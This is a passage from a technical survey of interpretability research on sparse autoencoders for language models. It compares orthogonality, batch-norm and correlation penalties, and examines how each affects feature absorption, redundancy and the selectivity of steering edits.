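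The bi-orthogonality term pushes the dot product eᵢ · dⱼ towards zero for every pair of different top-level latents, where eᵢ is the encoder weights of latent i and dⱼ is the decoder direction of latent j. When the product is zero, latent j's contribution to the reconstruction does not change how strongly latent i responds. The term is meant to discourage redundancy, such as several latents for "dog". Two copies of a latent cannot satisfy the condition, because an encoder that responds to its own latent's decoder direction also responds to an identical one.

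Absorption can satisfy it perfectly, though. In the proof by Chanin and colleagues, the parent latent has the encoder f₁ − δf₂ and the child latent has the decoder f₂ + δf₁. Since f₁ and f₂ are perpendicular and have length 1, the dot product is

(f₁ − δf₂) · (f₂ + δf₁) = δ − δ = 0

The child's encoder, f₂, is also perpendicular to the parent's decoder, f₁. The bi-orthogonality term therefore stays at zero from full separation to full absorption, while the OrtSAE penalty rises from 0 to 0.5.

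Trained autoencoders show the same kind of adjustment. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that a latent's encoder and decoder tended to be less similar when its decoder direction had a close neighbour.

Muchane and colleagues added their penalty to make latents easier to combine, but could not tell whether it did. It kept dead latents below 1%, and they used it in place of the usual auxiliary loss. The full two-level autoencoder had less absorption than a TopK baseline and less duplication across languages. On the same text in English and French, its eight most active latents differed by 8.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 16, compared with 9.8 for the baseline. But these comparisons are between whole architectures, so they don't isolate the effect of the penalty.

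To test the term separately, the researchers trained versions with and without it on Gemma-2-2B's unembedding vectors, which the model uses to score each possible next token. They inspected the latents by eye and saw no clear benefit for interpretability or hierarchy. This is limited evidence against stronger penalties, because their formula makes the term very small. It divides the overall size of the dot products by the number of pairs, so with 2,048 latents and a typical dot product of 0.02, the term would be about 0.00001, which is then multiplied by a weight of 0.025.

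### Related concepts

Penalties on alignment work best when two latents overlap because they share a third concept. In the earlier punctuation example, latents for a complete comma and a complete full stop had a cosine similarity of 0.8, so pᵢ would be 0.64 for each. Replacing them with a general punctuation latent and separate latents for what is specific to each mark would reduce pᵢ to 0, but every punctuation mark would then activate two latents instead of one. The decomposition of "Queen" follows the same pattern.

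Networks may also place related concepts near one another without representing what they share as a separate concept. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) builds on evidence that language models represent a parent concept at right angles to its children, but that siblings can overlap. Under this structure, which the paper calls conditional orthogonality, directions at different levels of a hierarchy must be perpendicular, while those at the same level can be at any angle to each other.

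Suppose "dog" has the direction (1, 0, 0), and the parts specific to "corgi" and "greyhound" have the directions (0, 0.8, 0.6) and (0, 0.8, −0.6). The two breed directions have a cosine similarity of 0.28. A corgi might produce the activation (2, 0.8, 0.6). An encoder that takes dot products with these directions gets 2 for "dog", 1 for "corgi" and a false reading of 0.28 for "greyhound".

Matching pursuit avoids the false reading without changing the directions. It first selects "dog", the best match, and subtracts its contribution. That leaves (0, 0.8, 0.6), which matches "corgi" exactly. Subtracting "corgi" leaves nothing, so the method never selects "greyhound". In general, the remainder after each step is perpendicular to the direction just used, so the next selection tends to cover something that direction does not.

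The paper tests this on 20 artificial concepts. Eleven are parents, and three of those have three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders preserved the similarity between siblings but absorbed parents into their children. A Matryoshka autoencoder kept parents and children separate but gave siblings negative cosine similarities that the true concepts did not have. The matching pursuit autoencoder recovered both the separation between levels and the similarities between siblings when siblings were at most moderately similar. When they were very similar, it still separated the levels but captured the sibling relations less accurately.

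On image models, matching pursuit produced dictionaries with more overlap overall than standard autoencoders did, but less overlap among latents that fired on the same input. Both comparisons use the Babel function, which is the largest sum of absolute cosines between one direction and a group of others. A penalty like OrtSAE's would penalize all of the overlap in the dictionary, even between latents that are never active together.

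Low overlap among active latents is partly built into the method, because selecting one latent leaves little for a similar one to explain. Copies that divide a concept by context would also pass a test for such overlap, since they never fire together. In the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, matching pursuit explained the most variance but matched the true concepts poorly. Conditional orthogonality may therefore be more useful for describing related concepts than for finding them reliably.

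It also complicates the interpretation of another OrtSAE result. Korznikov and colleagues linked latents with similar directions into a network and measured how often two neighbours of the same latent were also linked to each other. OrtSAE had much less of this clustering than BatchTopK, and they interpret this as greater independence. That is an improvement if the clusters consisted of duplicates, but if they were families of related concepts whose directions are also close together in the language model, the penalty has removed some of the model's structure from the latents.

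### Concepts that form a curve

The assumption that concepts are at right angles is least accurate when they lie along a curve. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring days are 51 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.62 and each day's pᵢ is 0.39. For twelve months, the similarity is 0.87 and pᵢ is 0.75. A dictionary with a separate latent for every month would have a high penalty even though each latent represented a different concept.

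In two dimensions, at most four directions can avoid the penalty entirely: the positive and negative halves of two perpendicular axes. These directions can reconstruct the whole circle of months, but a month between two axes needs two latents, and neither represents that month alone. Making the directions as separate as possible can therefore still mix the concepts a person would name.

An orthogonality penalty might also help rarer concepts, which *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* warns could be crowded out. The penalty increases the loss when many similar directions cover a curve, so it might free some latents for those concepts.

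Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware autoencoder, SASA, instead makes each dictionary unit a group of several decoder directions. For each input, it keeps the groups with the largest total response and sets the others to zero. A single group can represent a whole circle, and its directions do not have to be perpendicular. A further penalty shrinks groups that use more dimensions than they need. For a single concept spread evenly over a circle or sphere, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the best solution uses one group, provided the penalty is not too strong. They do not prove this for activations that contain several concepts.

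In Mistral-7B, the average activations for the twelve months formed a complete ring, in calendar order, inside one group of directions. The model appears to use this ring, because moving an activation around it changed which month the model predicted. Removing the part of the activation that lay in the month group's directions lowered the probability of a month name as the next word from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing the part in the weekday group's directions lowered it only to 84.7%.

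On GPT-2, they compared 4,096 groups of six directions with standard autoencoders that had the same number of directions in total.

| Measure | SASA | Best standard autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Full absorption of first letters | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Average absorption across ten families, such as months and colours | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in identifying the member of a family | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Language-model performance retained | 98.7% | 99.7% |
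| Automated interpretability | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The family absorption test somewhat favours SASA because it scores a whole group against individual latents. The first-letter test avoids this bias by scoring single coordinates for every autoencoder. A Matryoshka autoencoder did worse than BatchTopK on that test, unlike in the studies of Gemma-2-2B, so the ranking of methods seems to depend on the model or the training setup.

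Related concepts can also share a group, and they then have to be told apart within it. One GPT-2 group responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region of the group's six dimensions. Knowing only that the group is active is not enough to identify which of the four is present. This may be why the interpretability score is lower.

### Angles depend on the coordinates

Cosine similarity depends on the choice of coordinates, which the model's behaviour does not determine. Let "red" have the direction (1, 0) and "square" the direction (0, 1), and suppose the next step of a network reads their strengths with the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). Now change the coordinates so that "square" has the direction (1, 1), and change the weights for reading redness to (1, −1). The activation for a red square with both strengths at 1 changes from (1, 1) to (2, 1), but the network still reads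 a redness of 2 − 1 = 1 and a squareness of 1. Its output is the same for every input, but the cosine similarity of the two concepts has risen from 0 to 0.71, and pᵢ from 0 to 0.5.

Hu and colleagues make this argument for the last step of a language model, which turns an activation into scores for the next token, and then extend it to earlier layers. The argument is less exact there because the normalisation steps in real models depend on the activation's length, which such a change can alter.

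They therefore replace the ordinary dot product with one that treats the concept directions as perpendicular. If D is the matrix of those directions, the new product of two vectors u and v is

uᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹v

When there are exactly as many independent directions as dimensions, a suitable choice of inner product makes all of them perpendicular, whatever their original angles. Their orthogonality then follows from that choice and is not evidence that the concepts are distinct. With more directions than dimensions, no inner product makes them all perpendicular, and the Welch bound still applies.

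Nobody knows D in advance, so Hu and colleagues estimated DDᵀ from 100,000 activations per layer. This amounts to whitening, which rescales activations so that no direction dominates. They then measured the angles between activations for 128 named entities. In every family of language models they tested, the average angle was well away from 90 degrees under the ordinary dot product but was 90 degrees after whitening.

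Whitening would produce most of that correction in any data. After whitening, two independent activations have an average dot product of at most 1, while their average squared length equals the number of dimensions, which is 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B. The average cosine is therefore close to zero whether or not the new inner product reflects how the network represents concepts.

Hu and colleagues also trained JumpReLU autoencoders that explained 99.9% of the variance in activations for named entities. The learned directions were nearly perpendicular under the new inner product, without any orthogonality penalty. This is encouraging, although most pairs of random directions are nearly perpendicular too. Their stability score uses a quantile of the similarities instead of the largest, so a small share of closely aligned pairs may not lower it.

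Muchane and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the choice matters. When they trained an autoencoder on unembedding vectors, it learned recognisable categories such as cities and US states if the vectors were whitened first, but latents with no coherent meaning if they were not. This evidence is limited because they judged the latents by inspection and used unembedding vectors rather than activations. OrtSAE computes its cosines in the language model's original coordinates, so whitening the activations first could change which pairs of latents it pushes apart.

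## Penalties on firing patterns and on blended directions

An orthogonality penalty such as OrtSAE's compares decoder directions, not the inputs on which latents fire. It also compares directions two at a time, so it can miss a latent that blends small amounts of many others. Other penalties compare latents' activations across many inputs, or test how easily a few shared components can rebuild a direction. Some of them detect overlap that OrtSAE misses. But penalizing latents for firing together can also encourage absorption, because some concepts do occur together.

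### Comparing activations across a batch

An L1 penalty adds up activations one input at a time, so it is the same for one redness latent as for two that split redness between day and night. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead measures each latent over a whole batch. It collects latent i's activations on all the inputs into a list Zᵢ and takes the norm ‖Zᵢ‖, the square root of the sum of their squares. The table applies this to an object with redness 3, seen once by day and once by night.

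| Dictionary | Activations (day, night) | Total L1 | Sum of norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent | (3, 3) | 6 | 4.24 |
| Two latents, one for each context | (3, 0) and (0, 3) | 6 | 6 |
| Two latents at half strength | (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | 4.24 |

The sum of two lists' norms is at least the norm of their sum, and equals it only when the lists are proportional. The sum of norms therefore penalises splitting a concept into copies that fire in different contexts, which leaves L0 and L1 unchanged. It does not penalise copies that always fire together, but a tight limit on L0 can discourage those.

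The same norm can reverse the preference for absorption. In the earlier set of 100 inputs, a parent concept occurs alone in 20 inputs and with its child in 5, always at strength 1. The sums are

separate latents: √25 + √5 = 7.24

after absorption: √20 + √10 = 7.63

whereas L1 favoured absorption, by 27.1 to 30. When the parent latent stops firing on 5 of its 25 inputs, its norm falls only from 5 to 4.47. The child latent fires on just 5 inputs, and taking over the parent's part raises its norm from 2.24 to 3.16.

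With equal strengths, this works only if the parent occurs alone more often than with the child. If it occurs alone in 5 inputs and with the child in 20, the sum is 9.47 for separate latents and 8.56 after absorption, so absorption again gives the lower sum. A strong child makes the requirement stricter. In the earlier calculation for "short", the part specific to the word had strength 8 and the parent had strength 1, so the parent would have to occur alone more than 64 times as often as with the child. But a letter as common as S probably meets that requirement for a single word.

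Absorption can also be partial. If the child latent takes over a share a of the parent, the sum of norms rises with a only when

a ≥ 1 / (√(A/B) + 1)

where A is the sum of the parent's squared strengths on inputs without the child, and B is the sum of the child's squared strengths. In the example, A is 20 and B is 5, so the threshold is ⅓. The sum is lowest there, at 7.07, which means that the norm alone still favours a little absorption over none.

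Jin and colleagues checked this condition on Gemma-2-2B and found that 88.1% of 4,555 absorbing pairs met it. Most of the exceptions had only slight absorption. In the median pair, A was about 82 times B, which puts the threshold at about 0.10. For a pair that meets the condition, the norm pushes absorption down towards the threshold, not to zero, although Jin and colleagues describe the condition as a theoretical guarantee against absorption.

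### Restricting the penalty to similar directions

A penalty on every pair of latents would also push unrelated latents to merge. Jin and colleagues therefore apply it only to each latent i and the latent j with the closest decoder direction, and multiply it by their squared cosine similarity cᵢ²:

pᵢ = cᵢ² (‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖)

Negative cosines count as zero. The full penalty, called C²R for cross-sample consistency regularization, is the average of pᵢ over all latents.

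The factor cᵢ² protects unrelated latents from the penalty. In this example it also makes the penalty lower for separate parent and child latents than for absorption, regardless of the norms, as in OrtSAE. With separate latents, the cosine is 0 and so is the penalty. After full absorption, cᵢ² is 0.5 and the penalty is 3.8 for each latent. Even when the parent occurs alone in only 5 inputs and with the child in 20, the penalty is 0 for separate latents and 4.3 after absorption. The norms scale the penalty on an aligned pair, so latents that fire often and strongly incur a larger penalty than rare ones.

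Jin and colleagues trained autoencoders with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 100 active. They added C²R to BatchTopK and repeated each method five times. The table's last column measures how well the language model still predicts when reconstructions replace its activations, where 1 means no change.

| Autoencoder | Nearest-neighbour cosine | Absorption (95% interval) | Predictions preserved |
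|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.333 | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.962 |
| Matryoshka | 0.187 | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 0.960 |
| OrtSAE | 0.104 | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 0.962 |
| C²R | 0.099 | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 0.963 |

C²R cut absorption to about a third of the BatchTopK rate without making predictions worse. Its advantage over OrtSAE is less certain because the intervals overlap, but it also had less absorption than OrtSAE in single runs on a later layer, two larger models and two other sets of training data. On Llama-3-8B, the rate was 0.041 with C²R and 0.098 with OrtSAE. Matryoshka autoencoders had less absorption than C²R in every setting except Qwen3-8B, where all the rates were below 0.01.

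Removing parts of the penalty shows why it has to be selective. When Jin and colleagues dropped the cosine factor, absorption stayed low, at 0.052, but the nearest-neighbour cosine rose to 0.433, higher than BatchTopK's, and the prediction score fell to 0.844. When they applied the penalty to all pairs instead of nearest neighbours, absorption fell to 0.026 and the nearest-neighbour cosine rose to 0.566. Both changes raised the automated interpretability score, which was 0.924 with the full penalty and 0.987 without the cosine factor. A dictionary can evidently become easier to describe while its directions become more alike and its reconstructions worse.

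Adding C²R to OrtSAE lowered the nearest-neighbour cosine from 0.105 to 0.066. Absorption fell only from 0.061 to 0.052, a change within the variation between runs, so the two penalties may reduce much of the same absorption. But 4.6% of latents were dead with OrtSAE, compared with 0.9% with C²R, which fits Jin and colleagues' argument that a weaker penalty on rare latents gives them time to develop.

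That leniency could also leave overlap between rare latents uncorrected. To check for this, Jin and colleagues compared absorption across the 26 first letters and found no sign that it was worse for rarer letters. However, 26 spelling concepts are a small sample of what a dictionary with 65,536 latents represents. Jin and colleagues also warn that C²R may suppress distinct concepts whose directions are moderately aligned.

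### Penalising directions that are easy to rebuild

OrtSAE and C²R rely on a latent's closest neighbour. Levinson instead penalises a latent when a second, smaller autoencoder can rebuild its decoder direction from a few shared components. The penalty is a weight times the average, over all latents, of the decomposability score defined earlier, exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖² / σ²).

The two autoencoders take turns training. For ten steps, the main one learns to reconstruct activations while the penalty moves each of its directions away from the second autoencoder's current reconstruction of that direction. For the next five, the second autoencoder learns to reconstruct the new directions. A small shift in a direction therefore lowers the penalty only until the second autoencoder learns to reconstruct the shifted direction.

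The earlier latent that blends nine perpendicular concepts equally shows the second autoencoder's advantage over pairwise penalties. OrtSAE gives this latent a penalty of only 0.11. If the second autoencoder has components for the nine concepts and uses eight of them, the squared error is 1/9. With σ² = 1, the score is 0.89, close to the maximum of 1.

Weak absorption remains hard to detect. The latent for "short" had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, so a component for that direction alone would explain only about 1% of the latent. The score would rise only from 0.368 to 0.373. Levinson did not measure absorption.

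Levinson tested the method on GPT-2 large, using 20,480 latents with an average of 64 active. The main measure was the average absolute phi coefficient over about 209 million pairs of latents. The table shows the change relative to an autoencoder without the penalty, with σ² = 1.

| Penalty weight | Average co-occurrence | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −3.8% | +3.5% |
| 0.3 | −7.5% | +9.3% |
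| 1.0 | +2.8% | +19.6% |

Levinson selected the middle setting, which made the language model's loss 3.1% higher than with the original activations, compared with 2.5% for the unpenalised autoencoder. The strongest weight increased co-occurrence at all three values of σ² that Levinson tried, which contradicts the paper's statement that the effect grows steadily with the weight. Levinson suggests that too strong a penalty separates directions even when their overlap reflects real structure in the data.

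*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) describes a similar risk for concept directions learned from labels. It adds an orthogonality term to the loss that fits those directions, and warns that if this term dominates, the directions will most likely become random perpendicular ones that no longer match the concepts. A sparse autoencoder has no labels, so only the reconstruction error limits this risk.

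The 7.5% reduction in average co-occurrence, from 0.00227 to 0.00210, may also overstate the effect. To rule out chance, Levinson reports that four separately trained autoencoders without the penalty averaged about 0.00215 and varied by only 0.00001. The baseline of 0.00227 is well above that range. The penalised autoencoder's co-occurrence is only about 2% lower than the average of those four runs, though the comparison may not be fair if Levinson trained or measured them differently.

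The second piece of evidence is an automated interpretability test, in which a language model uses a description of a latent to distinguish a real example of its activation from an altered one. Scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 is equivalent to guessing. The average rose by 7.6%, from 0.230 to 0.248, but only 51.6% of latents scored higher than their closest match in the unpenalised autoencoder. Levinson acknowledges that a narrower latent could also score higher without being a more basic concept, and therefore looked for latents that had split into several distinct meanings.

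In GPT-2 large, two latents replaced a single latent for the word "too", one for excess, as in "too hot", and one for addition, as in "me too". In Gemma-2-9B, one latent for food and two for web browsers replaced a latent for "cookies". These replacements plausibly separate blended meanings, although the two browser latents may repeat each other. The scores did not consistently improve. The original "too" latent scored 0.73, and its replacements scored 0.68 and 0.17.

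The separations were also incomplete. If two latents never fire together, the squares of their phi coefficients with a third latent add up to at most 1. The food latent and one of the browser latents had coefficients of 0.741 and 0.875 with the original "cookies" latent, whose squares add up to 1.31. The two must therefore fire on some of the same tokens, and the phi coefficient between them must be at least 0.32. For the two "too" latents, the minimum is 0.14.

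The Gemma experiment otherwise offers limited support. With the same settings as on GPT-2 large, the interpretability score rose by 8.6%, but the effects on co-occurrence were small and mixed, and the autoencoders had not finished training.

### Penalising correlated activations

A more direct approach is to penalise latents whose activations rise and fall together. Oursland does this in the model without a decoder described earlier, using the penalty

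the sum of r² over all ordered pairs of different units

where r is the correlation between two units' outputs across a batch. A pair contributes 0 if it is uncorrelated and 2 if the units are exact copies.

Oursland derives this penalty from the determinant of the units' covariance matrix. For two units with variances v₁ and v₂, the determinant is

v₁v₂(1 − r²)

which falls to zero if either unit stops varying or if the two become copies. The correlation penalty prevents copies, and the separate variance penalty prevents dead units.

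In the earlier experiment on handwritten digits, removing the term that attracts units to the data changed the redundancy score only from 29 to 28, so the low score did not depend on that term. But the penalty directly minimises this score, so a low value shows that training worked as intended, not that the units represent different concepts.

Other results suggest the units remained useful. A simple classifier identified 93.4% of digits from their outputs, compared with 90.3% for a standard sparse autoencoder of the same width and about 92% for the raw pixels. Reconstruction was much worse, with an error of 0.143 versus 0.026 for the standard autoencoder, although Oursland had to run the encoder's weights in reverse because the model has no decoder.

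Oursland also reports that, without any sparsity penalty, only 27% of the units had nonzero outputs on a typical input. This figure is hard to compare with one from a sparse autoencoder, because an output of zero in Oursland's model means that the unit matches the input well. The experiments used only 64 units and no language model. Oursland notes that Barlow Twins and VICReg, two methods for training image models without labels, use similar penalties at a larger scale.

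### Separate terms for size, concentration and duplication

*Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) uses a correlation penalty as one of several loss terms for training a concept bottleneck on text. The method attaches a small module to each of several layers of a language model. The module turns each token's activation into a few dozen concept values and multiplies each value by a learned gate between 0 and 1. The method then averages the values over the tokens, using learned weights, and predicts a label from the result. The concepts come from training on those labels rather than from reconstructing activations, and language models name them afterwards.

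Three of the terms correspond to different meanings of a simple, non-repetitive code:

- An L1 term penalises large concept values.
- An exclusivity term penalises evidence that is spread over many concepts. It divides each concept's absolute value by the total for that input, which gives shares pⱼ, and computes their entropy, −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ.
- A correlation term penalises duplicates. Ranjbar and colleagues call it an orthogonality loss, but it averages the squared correlations between concept values across a batch and does not compare directions.

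The codes (4, 0) and (2, 2) show how the L1 and exclusivity terms differ. Both have an L1 of 4, but the entropy is 0 for (4, 0) and 0.69 for (2, 2). Halving the second code to (1, 1) halves its L1 and leaves its entropy unchanged. An autoencoder could therefore lower its L1 by shrinking every value, but it can lower the entropy only by changing their relative sizes.

Ranjbar and colleagues tested the terms by removing them one at a time from a model that recognises 28 emotions in short texts. The figures are averages over five runs. Redundancy is the average absolute correlation between pairs of concepts, and concentration is the share of an input's total concept value that comes from its ten largest concepts.

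| Training terms | Redundancy | Concentration | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss only | 0.250 | 0.068 | 0.450 |
| All selected terms | 0.208 | 0.130 | 0.453 |
| Without L1 | 0.228 | 0.076 | 0.455 |
| Without exclusivity | 0.214 | 0.120 | 0.462 |
| Without the correlation term | 0.220 | 0.130 | 0.455 |

The terms reduced redundancy without a clear loss of accuracy, at least compared with the same bottleneck trained only to predict. (An ordinary fine-tuned model, with no bottleneck, reached an F1 of 0.523 in the main experiments.) But removing the L1 term raised redundancy by 0.020, while removing the correlation term, which was designed to prevent duplicates, raised it by only 0.012. The L1 term also accounted for most of the increase in concentration, which the exclusivity term was meant to produce.

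This does not show that L1 generally protects better against duplicates. The L1 weight was four times the correlation term's weight and six times the exclusivity term's, although the terms also have different scales. The concepts were also far from sparse to begin with, so shrinking many weak values may have removed correlations that a sparse autoencoder would not have had.

The relative weakness of the exclusivity term contrasts with earlier work. *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (2021) uses an entropy term to make a classifier rely on few concepts for each category. The entropy term reduced the scores of concepts unrelated to the category to zero, whereas L1 did not reduce them enough. However, the entropy term applies to a concept's importance for a whole category, while the exclusivity term applies to the concept's value on a single input.

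Another way to prevent duplicates is to train a classifier to tell concepts apart. *EDUCE* (2019) extracts a passage of text for each concept it detects and trains a second classifier to identify the concept each passage came from. If two concepts select the same passages, the classifier cannot distinguish them and the loss rises. Two redness latents that divide the concept by context would pass this test, because "red by day" and "red by night" would select different passages. They would also satisfy an exclusivity term, since only one fires at a time. Their correlation penalty would be almost zero, because their phi coefficient in the earlier table of invented pairs was −0.11, which gives an r² of about 0.01.

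### When the concepts themselves are correlated

A correlation penalty rests on the assumption that correct latents would be uncorrelated, but the concepts in real data are often correlated. Zhang and colleagues point out that when one concept is nested in another, as "dog" is in "animal", every input that activates the child's latent should ideally activate the parent's too.

The 100 inputs illustrate the effect of penalizing this. The table gives each penalty's value for separate latents and after full absorption.

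| Penalty | Separate | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| L1, total | 30 | 27.1 |
| Exclusivity, total | 3.5 | 0 |
| Squared correlation between the latents | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| OrtSAE, per latent | 0 | 0.5 |
| C²R, per latent | 0 | 3.8 |

The exclusivity and correlation terms both favour absorption, as L1 does. The correlation is zero when the parent latent's activation on inputs with the child equals its average on all other inputs, which is 20/95, or 0.21. The child latent has then absorbed 79% of the parent's activation on those inputs. A dictionary that minimised this penalty would have uncorrelated latents, but its "animal" latent would fire only weakly on dogs.

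Absorption also lowers the size of the phi coefficient, so a fall in average co-occurrence in Levinson's results could come from more absorption as well as from less blending. Levinson's penalty acts on directions and does not directly reward absorption, but choosing the penalty's settings by co-occurrence might reward it.

Correlation penalties can encourage mixing even when neither concept contains the other. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) uses the example of body height and foot size. Suppose both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Two latents that represent them separately have a squared correlation of 0.64. Now replace them with the scaled sum and difference:

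(height + foot size) / √2 and (height − foot size) / √2

These have variances of 1.8 and 0.2 and are uncorrelated. The penalty therefore favours one latent for overall size and another for how large someone is relative to their feet, and each mixes both original concepts.

The paper proves a related result for variational autoencoders, which learn to generate data from a small set of latent variables and usually assume that those variables are independent. Under this assumption, a representation that separates correlated factors cannot reach the highest possible likelihood, so training pushes the model toward one that mixes them. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) describes two variants, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, that enforce independence by penalising total correlation, a measure of dependence that is zero only when all the latent variables are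 independent. This is a stricter condition than zero correlation between pairs.

Another penalty used by Ranjbar and colleagues discourages texts from relying on the same concepts, whether or not the texts have the same label. They disabled it for emotions, partly because related emotions share evidence. Turning it on lowered redundancy slightly, from 0.208 to 0.202, but also lowered F1 from 0.453 to 0.442.

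C²R does not penalise two latents with perpendicular directions, however often they fire together. "Red" and "square" can therefore remain separate even in data where every red thing is square. But latents with similar directions can also represent different concepts. For example, the latents for neighbouring months on a circle have closely aligned directions and would usually fire on different inputs. Two latents that split a single concept by context show the same pattern, so C²R penalises both cases and cannot distinguish them.

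## Whether separated concepts can be changed independently

An edit to a network should change the intended concept and leave the others alone. A dictionary can be hard to use for this even when it looks well separated by its directions or firing patterns.

### Detecting four known concepts

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested detection and editing on the same concepts. They generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences from a grammar with random choices. Each sentence had labels for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). To correlate two concepts, they added sentences in which both occurred, such as positive sentences about science. They trained autoencoders on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using data with different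 levels of correlation, and left the language models unchanged.

The study compared ReLU, TopK and SpaDE autoencoders with SSAEs, which learn from the difference between the activations for two sentences. It also included public autoencoders trained on ordinary text and, as an upper reference, a linear probe trained with labels for each value of each concept.

Their matching score is the mean correlation coefficient. For each value, such as "past tense", they find the latent whose activation correlates most strongly with it, then average these correlations over all the concepts. The score is 1 if every value has a latent that correlates perfectly with it.

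The probes scored much higher than the autoencoders until the correlation in the training data reached 0.9. SSAEs scored highest or nearly highest among the autoencoders, and their scores were stable even when two concepts always occurred together. The probes' and SpaDE's scores were stable up to a correlation of 0.5. The public autoencoders scored about as well as the best ones trained on the generated sentences, so detecting these concepts did not require a dataset built around them.

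To find out why the autoencoders fell short of the probes, Mueller and colleagues measured how much each latent helps to predict each concept. If rⱼ is the share of a latent's importance that belongs to concept j, its disentanglement score is

1 + Σ rⱼ log rⱼ

With four concepts and logarithms to base 4, a latent that helps predict only one concept scores 1, a latent that helps equally with two scores 0.5, and a latent that helps equally with all four scores 0. A second score, completeness, applies the same formula to how one concept is spread across the latents.

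For these four concepts, every type of autoencoder had high disentanglement, meaning that most latents tracked a single concept. Completeness was low, as each concept was spread over many latents. Probes limited to a few latents generally improved until they could use about ten.

### Steering one concept

Mueller and colleagues then took the best-matching latent for each concept value and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. They added the autoencoder's reconstruction error back to the activation, so that only the change to the latent could affect the language model. They used probes on the model's final layer to measure how the log-odds of every concept value shifted.

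They defined a latent's selectivity as the size of the shift that steering it causes in its own concept, divided by the total size of the shifts it causes in other concepts. If steering the "past tense" latent shifts the log-odds of past tense by 2 and those of the other concepts by a total of 4, its selectivity is 0.5. Independence divides the same number by the total shift that steering the other concepts' latents causes in this concept. The table gives the averages for autoencoders trained with a weak (0.1) or strong (0.9) correlation between two concepts.

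| Autoencoder, correlation | Pythia independence | Pythia selectivity | Gemma independence | Gemma selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU, 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| TopK, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| TopK, 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| SSAE, 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| SSAE, 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

Steering strengthened the intended concept, but every average selectivity is below 1, so the side effects typically added up to more than the intended effect. Each side effect can still be modest. If the totals cover all 11 concept values, seven to nine of them belong to other concepts, so each side effect is on average about half the size of the intended effect at a selectivity of 0.25, and about a seventh at 0.84. Some concepts did much better than average, with a selectivity of up to 1.29.

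Detection scores predicted these results poorly. SSAEs were among the best at detection, but TopK autoencoders were more selective in all four comparisons. Correlated training data did not explain the side effects either, since selectivity rose in four of the six cases when the correlation increased from 0.1 to 0.9.

Latents might also have interfered with one another's effects. Mueller and colleagues steered two latents at once and compared the shift with the sum of the shifts from steering each alone. The sum predicted the combined shift with an R² of at least 0.98, so the side effects came from the individual latents and not from interactions between them.

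In the rotated dictionary from the earlier two-concept example, the latents have perpendicular directions, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), and additive effects, but neither can change one concept alone. Raising the first latent by 1 raises both "red" and "square" by 0.71. Raising the second by 1 raises "red" by 0.71 and lowers "square" by 0.71. Raising both by 1 raises "red" by 1.42 and leaves "square" unchanged, which is the sum of the separate effects.

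Steering a latent can also add a concept that the latent does not detect. For example, a child latent that has absorbed part of its parent may respond only to the child concept, but steering it also adds some of the parent. Mueller and colleagues did not establish whether the side effects they found arose this way or in later layers of the model. They cite earlier evidence that the latents that detect a concept in the input are mostly different from those that control it in the output.

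The experiment covers four concepts in artificial sentences. Setting a latent to five times its maximum may cause side effects that a smaller change would not. Mueller and colleagues suggest that methods that optimise for orthogonality may fail to find independent mechanisms, but the experiment does not include autoencoders with an orthogonality penalty.

### Adapting a language model to a penalised dictionary

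*Superposition Without Interference?* tests whether such a penalty makes edits cleaner. The researchers started with a TopK autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and k set to 20, and trained it further on mathematical word problems. The loss was

‖x − x̂‖ / ‖x‖ + λ × the sum of (dᵢ · dⱼ)² over pairs of latents

To save computation, each training step sampled 1,024 latents at random and penalised every pair among them, including pairs whose directions point opposite ways. OrtSAE instead penalises each latent's nearest neighbour.

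The researchers then froze the decoder and inserted the autoencoder halfway through the language model, so that all information had to pass through it. They trained the encoder and a small set of adjustments to the model's attention weights to predict text with the autoencoder in place. The results therefore apply to a model trained to work with the dictionary, not to the original Gemma.

The main test used 12 latents for male first names and 30 word problems about men. Each edit switched off the latent for the man's name and added the direction for another name at strength 200. Trying every pair of names gave 3,960 cases. After a clean edit, the model should solve the same problem using the new name.

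With no penalty, the new name appeared in 62.2% of the solutions. This share rose with each increase in the penalty strength λ, reaching 74.9% at the highest value, 0.0001. The old name almost never remained at any setting. Accuracy did not change significantly, either in this test or on a standard set of word problems without edits.

Interpretability did not change significantly either. A language model given a description of a latent picked the matching text from five options in 37–47% of cases, compared with 20% by chance. But training with the strongest penalty left about a third fewer latents in use than training without a penalty.

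Two other measures reflect side effects more directly. One is the share of the unedited solution's text that reappears, in the same order, in the edited solution. The other is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the use of latents differs between the two solutions.

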